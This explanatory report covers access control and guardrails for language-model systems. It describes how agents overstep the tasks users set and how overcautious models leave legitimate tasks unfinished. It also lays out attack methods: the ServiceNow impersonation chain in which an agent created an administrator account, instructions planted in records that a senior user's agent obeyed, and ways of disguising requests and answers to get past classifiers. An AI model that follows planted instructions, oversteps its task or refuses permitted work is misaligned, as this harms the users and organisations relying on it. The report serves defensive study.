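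The 90% is also probably a little flattering. Each test set had 500 allowed requests, 300 from a real role without permission, 100 from a role outside the organisation and 100 with a corrupted role label, such as "01.02" in place of "1.2". ModernBERT Large refused 4.7% of the allowed requests and granted 18.9% of those from a real role without permission. Those two groups alone give an error rate of

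$$\frac{500 \times 0.047 + 300 \times 0.189}{800} \approx 0.10$$

which matches the published accuracy exactly. The other 200 requests therefore seem to be missing from the headline figure. Including them would lower the accuracy to about 87%.

Corrupted labels were the hardest category, with rejection rates between 28% and 67% across all models and both datasets. A typing mistake in a staff directory could produce such a label, but in ordinary code it would do little harm. The program would look up "01.02", find no such role and refuse, following the rule of denying access by default that RAND lists among OWASP's recommendations. A model has no such lookup, so it treats "01.02" as text that resembles "1.2" and often responds as if the label were "1.2".

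Almheiri and colleagues also tested false claims about a user's role. The application adds the user's role before each message. Users cannot edit this label, but they can claim a higher role in the message itself. An LLM classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B resisted 70% of these attempts, or 87% after the team added similar examples to its training data. The remaining 13% of attempts succeeded because of the competition between labels and wording described in the previous section.

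The same model did much better with topics that were off limits to everyone, such as violence, refusing more than 99% of requests. Enforcing that kind of rule depends only on the topic of the request, while enforcing roles requires the model to combine the request with a label that may be only a few characters long, and to give opposite answers to identical questions.

Changes in the organisation are another difficulty. If Dana moves to payroll, the application can change her label. But if the company creates a new role, or decides that purchasing may now see travel budgets, someone has to retrain the model, whereas on a file server an administrator would edit one line of an access list. Almheiri and colleagues leave this problem to future research.

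### Permission tests with stronger models

All of these models were small, and the newest models follow written rules much better. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, took 1,215 test requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that evaluate access rules, and had models approve or refuse them. Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, with ten wrong refusals and one wrong approval, which let a user open a folder because he owned a document inside it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

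This is an impressive result for the larger model, but OpenFGA and Cedar supplied the correct answers. A company that has written its rules in a form these programs can read doesn't need a language model to apply them. The same is true of the access rules in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025), where models wrote database queries for users with four levels of access. Having another model check each query improved the refusals. For Mistral-7B on one dataset, a score that penalises both missed and needless refusals rose from 0.60 to 0.87 out of 1. But a short program marked the results by comparing the tables and columns in each query with the user's permissions, and a database can make that comparison itself.

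Models are more useful when permission depends on facts scattered across records. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave 12 current models office tasks in simulated companies, such as approving a payment when a recent notice may have lowered the approver's limit. It removed one enforcement check from each company's software, so a forbidden action would succeed if the model attempted it.

| Model | Forbidden tasks without a violation | Legitimate tasks completed |
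|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 99.1% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 4 | 98.2% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 62.7% | 90.6% |

GPT 6 Astra's caution left almost one in six legitimate tasks unfinished. A company that looked only at the safety column would miss this, and its staff might ask for wider permissions as a result.

In a follow-up with six of the models, Zhao and Lin changed only the records. The models went ahead in 3.5% of runs when the records showed that the user lacked permission, and in 10.3% when the relevant records were missing. Most of this difference came from four privacy tasks that required a complete running total or each person's consent, so the difference may not apply widely. Still, a system should refuse by default when evidence is missing.

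More reasoning may not help much. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability, staying within the task a user has set. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate was almost the same at low and high reasoning effort. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% of runs, against 21.6%), though consulting may not be the cause.

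### How a small leak rate adds up

Suppose a model wrongly discloses information in 5% of forbidden requests, which is far better than any system in Almheiri and colleagues' main results. If Dana makes 20 such requests and each outcome is independent of the others, the model has to refuse correctly 20 times in a row. The chance of that is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

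$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. After 90 requests it is about 99%. With a failure rate of 0.9%, which is GPT 6 Astra's in Zhao and Lin's main test, 20 requests give a 17% chance of at least one failure and 100 give about 60%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If the model's settings make it return the same answer to the same question every time, repeating the question gains nothing. If the model always disclosed the same 5% of the company's secrets and never the rest, Dana's chance of getting Omar's salary would stay at 5% however often she asked, although requests for 20 different secrets would still give her a 64% chance of learning at least one. Real models probably fall somewhere between these cases and full independence. A determined employee can also learn from each refusal and reword the next request, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed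 than the formula assumes.

Employees can also obtain forbidden information without meaning to. In a company of 400 people, if each person innocently asks for something forbidden once a month, a 5% failure rate means about 20 disclosures a month. Locking accounts after several refusals, as many login pages do after wrong passwords, would slow down a persistent employee but would not prevent these accidental disclosures.

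An ordinary permission check can also be wrong, but its errors don't accumulate this way, because it returns the same result every time unless somebody changes the permissions.

### Why an access list cannot protect a model's weights

The calculation assumes that the model has the secret and must decide whether to reveal it. This is always true when the company has trained the model on the secret. An access list can protect a file because the file is a separate object. The server checks the list before opening the file and returns nothing to anyone who isn't on it.

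Training does not store a payroll record as a separate object. It makes small adjustments to the model's weights, the billions of numbers the model uses to calculate each answer. Those weights also contribute to grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of the paper trade, and the model uses all of them for every user. No separate set of weights holds Omar's salary, so an administrator has nothing to attach a permission to. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) says that separating restricted knowledge from general ability is nearly impossible without making the model worse. Training the model to refuse makes it less likely to reveal the salary, but the salary remains in the weights, and a successful jailbreak can extract it.

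One strict solution, from *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), is to let people use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read everything in its fine-tuning data. This is secure, but a model trained on payroll records, board minutes and purchasing files would be available only to the few people with access to all three.

### Separate adapters for separate data

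Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, keep the restricted knowledge in separate pieces from the start. They divide a company's data into domains, each containing records that require the same access rights. For each domain they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of a shared model. The shared model itself stays unchanged. When a user signs in, ordinary code looks up her domains and loads only the matching adapters. If $S_u$ is the set of domains that user $u$ may access and $W_s$ the weights trained on domain $s$, the restricted weights available for her answers are

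$$W_{S_u} = \bigcup_{s \in S_u} W_s$$

The system would answer Dana's questions using the purchasing adapter and the shared model. It would not use the payroll adapter, so no wording of her questions could reveal what that adapter contains. The model makes no access decisions, so this guarantee depends on software outside it to verify who Dana is and stop her from altering her list of domains.

Many people need access to several domains at once, which makes access control harder. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three methods to handle this by measuring how much a model's score on a domain's questions dropped when it used adapters for other domains. A large drop means that authorised users get a real benefit from their access. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of factual questions, for users with access to two domains.

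| Method | How it combines domains | Gap in exact answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Runs both adapters and averages their effects | 0.20 | Performance collapses beyond two domains |
| Merge | Combines the adapters into one in advance | 0.18 | Performance declines as domains are added |
| Union | Trains a new adapter on the combined data | 0.59 | Each combination needs its own training |

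Union works best, but it needs a separate adapter for each combination of domains, and ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real companies to need far fewer. Each change to a domain's data would still require retraining every adapter that includes that domain.

*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) looks for a better way to merge adapters, but finds that a more elaborate geometric method does no better than simple averaging. It also disagrees with Jayaraman and colleagues about how to interpret a test that both papers use, which measures how easily an auditor can tell from the model's behaviour whether a text belongs to the active domain. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is certainty. Jayaraman and colleagues report scores between 0.93 and 1 with one domain active, and take this as proof that the domains are separate. *PermDoRA*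 reports about 0.61 with merged adapters, and treats any score above chance as a privacy weakness. Both interpretations make sense, because the score shows how strongly an adapter carries traces of its own data, which is a problem only if unauthorised people can load the adapter.

DOMBA, the design by Segal and colleagues, uses two models instead. Each trains on about half of the company's access levels, so a secret from payroll is in only one of them. When the system writes an answer, it combines the two models' probabilities for each possible next token, using an average that stays close to the lower value. One option is the harmonic mean:

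$$f(x, y) = \frac{2xy}{x + y}$$

In a simplified example, the model trained on data that includes Omar's salary might give the correct figure a value of 0.9, while the second model gives it 0.001. An ordinary average would be about 0.45, but the harmonic mean is about 0.002, so the salary is very unlikely to appear. Words that both models rate as likely, such as those in a standard business letter, keep their high values. For payroll staff, the company gives the second model extra training on payroll data, so that both models give the correct figure a high value.

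Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how much DOMBA, which combines two models, can expose of anything that only one of them knows. In tests on film reviews and recipes, it was about as useful as a model without protection. But the proof requires that no secret appears in both halves of the data, and in a real company an employee's salary may also appear in a budget, an email and the minutes of a meeting. Unlike separate adapters, which make a leak impossible, DOMBA only makes it improbable, and Jayaraman and colleagues argue that probabilistic protection isn't good enough for access control.

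### Filtering documents before the model reads them

Most companies can avoid the problem by leaving secrets out of the training data and having the application look them up when needed. The application searches only the files the user may open, as in Microsoft 365 Copilot. When Dana asks about Omar's pay, the model cannot disclose the figure, however often she asks, because it never receives it. If she moves to payroll, her next search can include the payroll files without any retraining.

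The position of the filter matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three arrangements:

- The application can store permissions with each piece of text and filter by them during the search. This works in most search systems, but every change of policy means updating many pieces.
- It can keep restricted material in a separate index, which is the strongest option for the most sensitive data but leads to a lot of duplication.
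- It can search everything and discard forbidden results before the model sees them. This is the easiest to build and the weakest, because one failure of the filter exposes the text.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of retrieval research, also finds late checks much riskier than early ones. According to the survey, enforcing permissions inside the database eliminates leaks between customers who share a system, but leaks return when the software has to infer permissions from ordinary language or when documents are mislabeled. The survey's example is *ARBITER* (2025), a filter that uses a language model to judge whether a document suits a user's role. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

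Segal and colleagues point out that retrieving documents may not be enough to teach a model a company's writing style or specialist vocabulary. A company that wants the model to learn these could train it on documents everyone is allowed to read and use retrieval for the rest.

### What is left for the model to judge

Filtering search results by the user's access rights also doesn't determine what the model may share with other people. For example, a payroll clerk who is allowed to see Omar's salary might ask the assistant to email Dana about an error in Omar's expense claim. The search can properly return both the claim and the salary, but the email should mention only the claim. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on office tasks of this kind. Depending on the model, between 15.8% and 50.9% of cases included at least one sensitive item that the recipient should not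 have received. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it passed on only about half of the information the recipient needed.

Code can help with part of this. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* recommends checking the rights of everyone in an interaction, so an assistant writing to Dana would use only documents that both she and the clerk may read. That would keep the salary out of the email, but it would also block the expense claim if Dana had no access to it, even though the purpose of the message may be to tell her about the error. Deciding which sentence of a document a colleague needs takes judgement, so a well-trained model is useful here.

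A model can also serve as an extra check that runs after the ordinary ones and can only refuse requests. It then can't widen anyone's access, but it can still block legitimate work. When Jing and colleagues added a second model to review Qwen3.5-27B's approvals, the second model caught the one wrong approval but also rejected 171 lawful requests.

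## Identity around the model: the ServiceNow agent impersonation flaw

Limiting a search to files the user may open keeps Omar's salary from Dana only if the application correctly identifies Dana. In January 2026 the business software company ServiceNow disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-12420, that let an outsider impersonate any user of its platform by supplying that user's email address, and then run AI agents with that user's rights. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni discovered the flaw and named it BodySnatcher. The software around the language model accepted the false identity, so he did not need to trick the model itself.

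### How the chat integration identified people

Large organizations use ServiceNow for internal requests such as support tickets and equipment orders. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, also works in outside apps such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, so employees can file a ticket without logging in to ServiceNow. When a message arrives from one of these apps, ServiceNow has to verify that it came through a genuine integration (the program that connects the two services) and identify the employee who wrote it.

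The integration authenticates with a fixed secret, which works like a password for a program. To identify the employee, ServiceNow can use a feature called auto-linking, which matches a person on the outside platform to a ServiceNow account. Virtual Agent then acts as that account for the rest of the conversation.

ServiceNow's Now Assist AI Agents application added new connections of this kind to let outside agents communicate with ServiceNow's own. Costello found that both checks were weak. Every customer's copy of the platform had the same secret, so anyone who learned it could contact any customer with these connections active. Auto-linking then required only an email address. Messages on this route bypassed the customer's normal sign-in page, so any password or phone code required there did not apply.

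### From a false name to an administrator's account

Costello judged that these two faults posed little risk by themselves. Virtual Agent's ordinary conversations follow paths a developer has set in advance, such as the steps for resetting a password. An impostor could also write to a human support worker under a colleague's name, but would never see the reply, which went to an address the impostor did not control.

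AI agents made the same faults far more dangerous. Costello found an internal workflow that ran agents through Virtual Agent. Any active agent would run if the user had the necessary permissions, although ServiceNow's users had generally believed that, outside testing, an agent could run only where a customer had deployed it. An impostor could get those permissions by impersonating an administrator. ServiceNow also supplied the application with an example agent that could create records in any table, including those for user accounts and roles.

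In his demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and had this agent create a new account with administrator rights. He then took over the account through the ordinary password reset. The agent asked for approval before each step, but the platform accepted approval from the same conversation, so Costello could give it himself. He didn't need to see the agent's replies, because the agent carried the details of the new account from one step to the next.

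| Missing or weak check | What happened without it | What would have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the customer's own integration? | One secret worked for every customer | A separate secret for each customer, changed regularly |
| Does this person own the account? | An email address was enough | A second factor, such as a code from an authenticator app |
| Has the customer approved this agent for this channel? | Any active agent could run | A list of permitted agents for each channel |
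| Does the agent need to write to this table? | The agent could create an administrator | A tool restricted to the tables its task requires |
| Is the real account holder approving the action? | The impostor gave the approval | A request sent to the account holder by another route |

Requiring a second authentication factor would have stopped the attack at the start. Single sign-on, in which staff log in through their company's central system, would not have been enough, because the impostor could have told the agent to enable another login method. Checks that come after the impersonation are generally weaker, because an impersonated administrator often has permission to change them.

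### Severity, repair and exploitation

ServiceNow gave the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), which contains ServiceNow's description and ratings, an attacker needed no account and no action from the victim. The flaw affected these versions:

| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
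| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The version ranges come from AppOmni. ServiceNow instead lists 5.0.26 as the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents, but the fix is the same.

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. A week later, ServiceNow had updated most of the copies it hosts and sent patches to customers who host their own. The company replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. The public advisory followed on January 12, 2026, which gave self-hosting customers about ten weeks to install the patch before the flaw became widely known.

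Costello calls these "point-in-time fixes" because a customer may have built its own connections with the same weaknesses. He recommends requiring a second factor for account linking, and warns that changing the setting has no effect unless the linking script also performs the check. He also advises companies to review new agents before deployment and switch off those they no longer use. AppOmni sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents, so its description of BodySnatcher as the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far deserves some caution, though ServiceNow itself assigned the score of 9.3.

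CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of exploitation before the October fix. As of January 14, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had also recorded none. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an impostor would have acted under a real user's name, and the activity could have looked like that user's own work.

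Two later ServiceNow cases are easy to confuse with this one. Fadilpašić (2026), in *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*, describes an API bug that someone apparently used to reach customer data. The Hacker News' *Critical ServiceNow AI Platform Flaw Exploited for Unauthenticated Code Execution* (2026) covers CVE-2026-6875, which let outsiders run code on the platform. A security firm reported attacks using that flaw in July 2026, while ServiceNow said it had seen no evidence of them on the instances it hosts.

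### Acting as Dana and acting for Dana

BodySnatcher was impersonation by an attacker, but many systems also use impersonation by design. When Dana's assistant sends a message, the mail server has to determine whose permissions to apply. It could use those of Dana's own account or those of the assistant, if the assistant has its own identity. It could also use those of a service account, an account for software that no single employee owns, which the assistant's tools may use to log in. A token is evidence of an identity rather than an identity itself.

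If the assistant works by impersonation, its token says only "Dana". The mail server can't distinguish a message Dana wrote from one the assistant sent, so neither can anyone who reads the logs later. With delegation, the token says "the office assistant, acting for Dana". The company can then switch off the assistant without locking Dana out, and the mail server can give the assistant fewer rights than Dana has. The actions it should allow are those that Dana, the assistant and the current task all permit:

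$$R = R_{\text{Dana}} \cap R_{\text{assistant}} \cap R_{\text{task}}$$

Dana may write to anyone, but the assistant may write only to colleagues, and its current task is to send a total to Omar. Omar is therefore the only permitted recipient, so the assistant cannot carry out a hidden request in the supplier's email to send back the price list.

Using a service account alone is worse than either arrangement if the account has wide permissions. The mail server receives only the account's identity, so it cannot apply the limits on Dana's access. The same problem occurs when a file-search tool logs in as an administrator.

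To support delegation, a token has to record more than a name. For Dana's request it might contain the following:

| What the token records | Value for Dana's request | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The person represented | Dana | The server can't apply her permissions |
| The agent acting | The office assistant | The logs show only Dana |
| How the person signed in | Password and second factor | A typed email address counts as much as a proper sign-in |
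| The service that may accept the token | The company's mail server | The token may also work on the file store |
| The permitted action | Send one message to Omar | The token has the excessive reach of PocketOS's |
| The expiry time | Ten minutes from now | A forgotten token stays useful for months |
| The issuer and its digital signature | The company's sign-in service | Anyone can write a token |

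If the assistant hands part of the work to another agent, the next token should also name that agent and grant no more access than the first token did. Otherwise the mail server can identify only the last agent in the chain, not who started it.

Delegation would not have corrected ServiceNow's main mistake, because a sign-in service that accepts an email address as proof of identity will issue a valid token to the wrong person. Delegation could still have reduced the damage, since an example agent without the right to create administrators could not have created one, whoever it was acting for.

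A correct token also doesn't stop an agent from following instructions in untrusted text. CyberScoop describes an earlier AppOmni experiment in which a user with few privileges planted instructions in a ServiceNow record. When a more senior user's agent later read the record, it followed the instructions and recruited more powerful agents to help. This worked even with ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection turned on. ServiceNow replied that the behaviours were intentional design choices, and updated its documentation. A delegated token would correctly name the senior user and the agent, since that user did start the task. Detecting the planted text requires a separate record of where data came from, such as the one CaMeL keeps.

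### Current work on standards

Standards bodies are mostly adapting methods that already exist for other software. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply two of these methods to AI agents and proposes no new protocols. The first is OAuth, a widely used family of standards for granting limited access, and the second is WIMSE, an architecture for giving running programs their own identities. Contributors from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta wrote the draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and continued it under another name, according to the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*.

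Authorization for long chains of agents needs more detail. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover both evidence of the user's consent and delegation through more than one agent. It is an individual proposal from July 2026, a type of draft anyone can submit, so it is much further from being a standard.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible US NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and the project is still collecting comments. Drawing on the responses so far, NIST wrote that many of the problems are "not new" and have troubled identity management for decades. BodySnatcher supports this view,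 because companies knew long before AI agents not to share one secret among all their customers.

### How Copilot summarised confidential emails

Access rules enforced in code can also fail, as one did in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026. Companies can label emails and files "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a coding error that let Copilot Chat use labelled emails anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder.

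Other folders were apparently unaffected, although TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent message may include earlier messages in its thread. Customers first reported the problem on January 21, 2026, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10. Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* says the problem began on January 21, but the error may well have existed before anyone noticed it. Microsoft has not disclosed how many organizations the error affected.

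The Office365ITPros article describes a test of the policy after the fix, using a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents because of the label.

Microsoft told Fox News that the error gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible because the emails were in the user's own folders. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is harder to accept because the policies still existed but Copilot was not applying them. Permission for Dana to read an email is separate from permission for Copilot to process it, and only the first check worked. The second check matters even when Dana wrote the email, because she could paste Copilot's summary into a report without noticing that part of it came from a confidential message.

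A tester could have found the error by putting one labelled email in Sent Items and asking Copilot about it, and correcting the code was enough to restore the rule. But one mistake in a central check can affect many customers at once, and Copilot had about 15 million paid seats.

Even a permission check that works perfectly can reveal too much if the permissions are too broad. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security experts are concerned about how much employees are already allowed to see. An employee might never find a badly protected layoff plan by browsing folders, but Copilot can find it in response to a simple question. Office365ITPros recommends a further setting that hides whole sites with sensitive content from Copilot.

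### What is new about these failures

BodySnatcher began with an authentication failure, because the platform accepted an email address as proof of identity. Once the platform treated the outsider as an administrator, it was correct to grant an administrator's rights. MITRE's category for missing authorization, CWE-862, covers software that doesn't check whether someone may perform an action. It fits only the later failure to check whether the customer had approved the agent for that channel. ServiceNow chose CWE-250, unnecessary privileges, which fits the powerful example agent but not the weak sign-in. OWASP's category of identity and privilege abuse is broad enough for both.

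*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), by Zhang, Li and colleagues at the University at Buffalo, provides evidence from many more flaws. They studied OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, where it can use the shell, files, browser and stored passwords. They examined its runtime, the code that builds prompts, reads the model's output, checks permissions and runs tools. The OpenClaw project published 602 security advisories between January 31 and May 15, 2026, and the researchers could recover suitable source code for 446 of them.

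| Weakness | Advisories out of 446 |
|---|---|
| Incorrect authorization (CWE-863) | 77 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 31 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 30 |
| Improper authorization (CWE-285) | 18 |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 10 |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 10 |

The names in the table are MITRE's. Zhang and colleagues call both CWE-285 and CWE-862 "missing authorization", but CWE-285 is a broader class that also includes faulty checks. Even if all 18 CWE-285 cases lacked a check, missing authorization would account for only 28 advisories, compared with 77 for incorrect authorization. The typical problem in OpenClaw was therefore a permission check that existed but could be bypassed or returned the wrong result.

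All of these weaknesses are familiar from ordinary software. The figures show that an agent can have hundreds of security flaws that better refusal training would not fix. They cover only disclosed flaws in one project, and they are not evidence that model failures are rare, because the team set out to find mistakes in source code.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the difference lies in the authority the code has. A faulty check in a recipe website might expose someone's saved recipes, while the same fault in OpenClaw can give an outsider control of a computer. BodySnatcher adds flexibility as a second difference. An impostor on ServiceNow was once limited to the fixed paths that developers had provided, but could now describe a goal to the example agent in ordinary language and leave it to work out the steps.

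Existing security tools are also poorly adapted to this code. Zhang and colleagues tested two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on 217 advisories that they had set aside while writing their own rules. Semgrep's standard rules caught 21.7% of them and CodeQL's caught 13.8%. With rules written for agents, the figures rose to 66.8% and 75.1%. These figures are generous, because a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the fix changed.

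The new rules also produced many false alarms. On a current version of OpenClaw, each scanner reported more than 3,400 possible problems, and only 6 of the 50 the team checked by hand matched a real vulnerability pattern. The scanners did worst on faults that depend on what the developer intended, such as a list of blocked addresses with one entry missing. An incomplete list looks the same in code as a complete one, so a reviewer has to know what the list should contain.

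## Guardrail failure: what tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers showed

Ordinary code could have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because the company knew exactly who should be able to create an administrator. Other rules depend on meaning, such as one that lets a chatbot explain how household chemicals behave but not help anyone make a chemical weapon. Developers enforce these rules with statistical guardrails, and people keep finding ways past them. Constitutional Classifiers, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, are a useful case because Anthropic has published many of their failures as well as their successes.

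### How refusals and classifiers fail

One kind of guardrail is the model's trained refusal. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, but also rewards it for following instructions and giving useful answers. Kumari's *Explained* describes jailbreaks as attempts to exploit the gap between these two objectives.

Refusals also generalise poorly to unfamiliar kinds of request. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's system, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to remove harmful behaviour by training a model on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to computer code. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by writing requests in an unusual style. A user can also spread a harmful request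 over several turns, so that no single message looks bad enough to refuse.

The other main guardrail is a separate classifier. An input classifier reads the request and an output classifier reads the answer. Since neither has to be helpful, they avoid the conflict between objectives, and the developer can retrain them without changing the main model. But they too learn from examples, so an unfamiliar request can fool them. A classifier that reads only one side of a conversation can also miss harm that is apparent only when both are read together.

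### Universal jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues were most concerned about universal jailbreaks. They define these as prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain, such as chemical weapons, and produce detailed, specific answers.

A single forbidden answer is usually much less dangerous. A person without scientific training would need help with many steps and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all *N* of them is

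$$0.6^{N}$$

which is about 0.6% for ten steps. A universal jailbreak would bring the chance at each step close to 100%, and the attacker could then expect to get the whole set. The model ignores retries and assumes that every step is equally hard, so the exact figure means little.

### From written rules to trained classifiers

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with purifying controlled chemicals. Anthropic turned the rules into classifiers in four steps:

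1. A model without refusal training wrote requests covering every category in the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. The team multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also had a model invent new attacks.
3. It added large collections of harmless text and trained language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.
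4. It chose the scores at which the classifiers would block a request or stop an answer.

The permitted categories matter as much as the restricted ones, because a classifier trained only on examples of dangerous chemistry may block all chemistry. When a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

The output classifier works while the main model is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability *p* that the finished answer will be harmful, and the application stops the answer if the estimate is too high. Users have already seen the earlier tokens by then, so the application cannot take them back. Late in training, the team therefore judged the classifier at token *t* by the highest estimate it had made so far:

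$$s_t = \max_{\tau \le t} p_\tau$$

This penalises a false alarm early in a harmless answer, even if the classifier's later estimates are low.

### The tests of 2025

Anthropic first used HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, to invite 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 of them were active. Participants received a description of the system and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A language model graded their results by comparing them with an unguarded model's answers.

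The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. Counting only answers with a similar level of detail, Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participant got six across all of their reports.

This was a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. The grading also had problems. Many of the better-scoring attacks made the question more innocent or produced very long answers that happened to match the grader's checklist, so some of the "successes" were probably of little use to an attacker. The team traced one apparent universal jailbreak to an ordinary programming error that let the application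 send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. They ran automated tests with 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods left out of the training data.

| Measure | Refusal training only | With the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | Over 95% |
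| Added refusals in 5,000 ordinary conversations | None | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added computing cost | None | 23.7% |

The average hides a larger burden on some users, since refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

Neither earlier test showed how well a usable system would withstand determined people, because the human testers had attacked an impractical version and the practical version had been tested by programs. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break the classifiers. Anthropic acknowledges that one participant found a universal jailbreak, and it paid $55,000 in prizes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later tests of the same basic design found four more jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Finding one took 27 hours on average.

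### The 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues traced many of these failures to the separation between the two classifiers. Some attackers got a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it among harmless material. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier could not read.

Such disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the guardrail may therefore receive bad advice. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that barely reduces the model's capability.

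The team replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. This was more robust but more expensive, so the final system uses it only for suspicious conversations. A probe, which reads the main model's internal activations as in the role-confusion experiments, screens everything at almost no cost. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

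$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works better than either part because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
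|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The evidence of greater robustness is weaker, because testers found so few flaws. At the first design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is probably better than the first, but one flaw in 1,736 hours of testing doesn't prove it. The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but the version of the first design in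 the table refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

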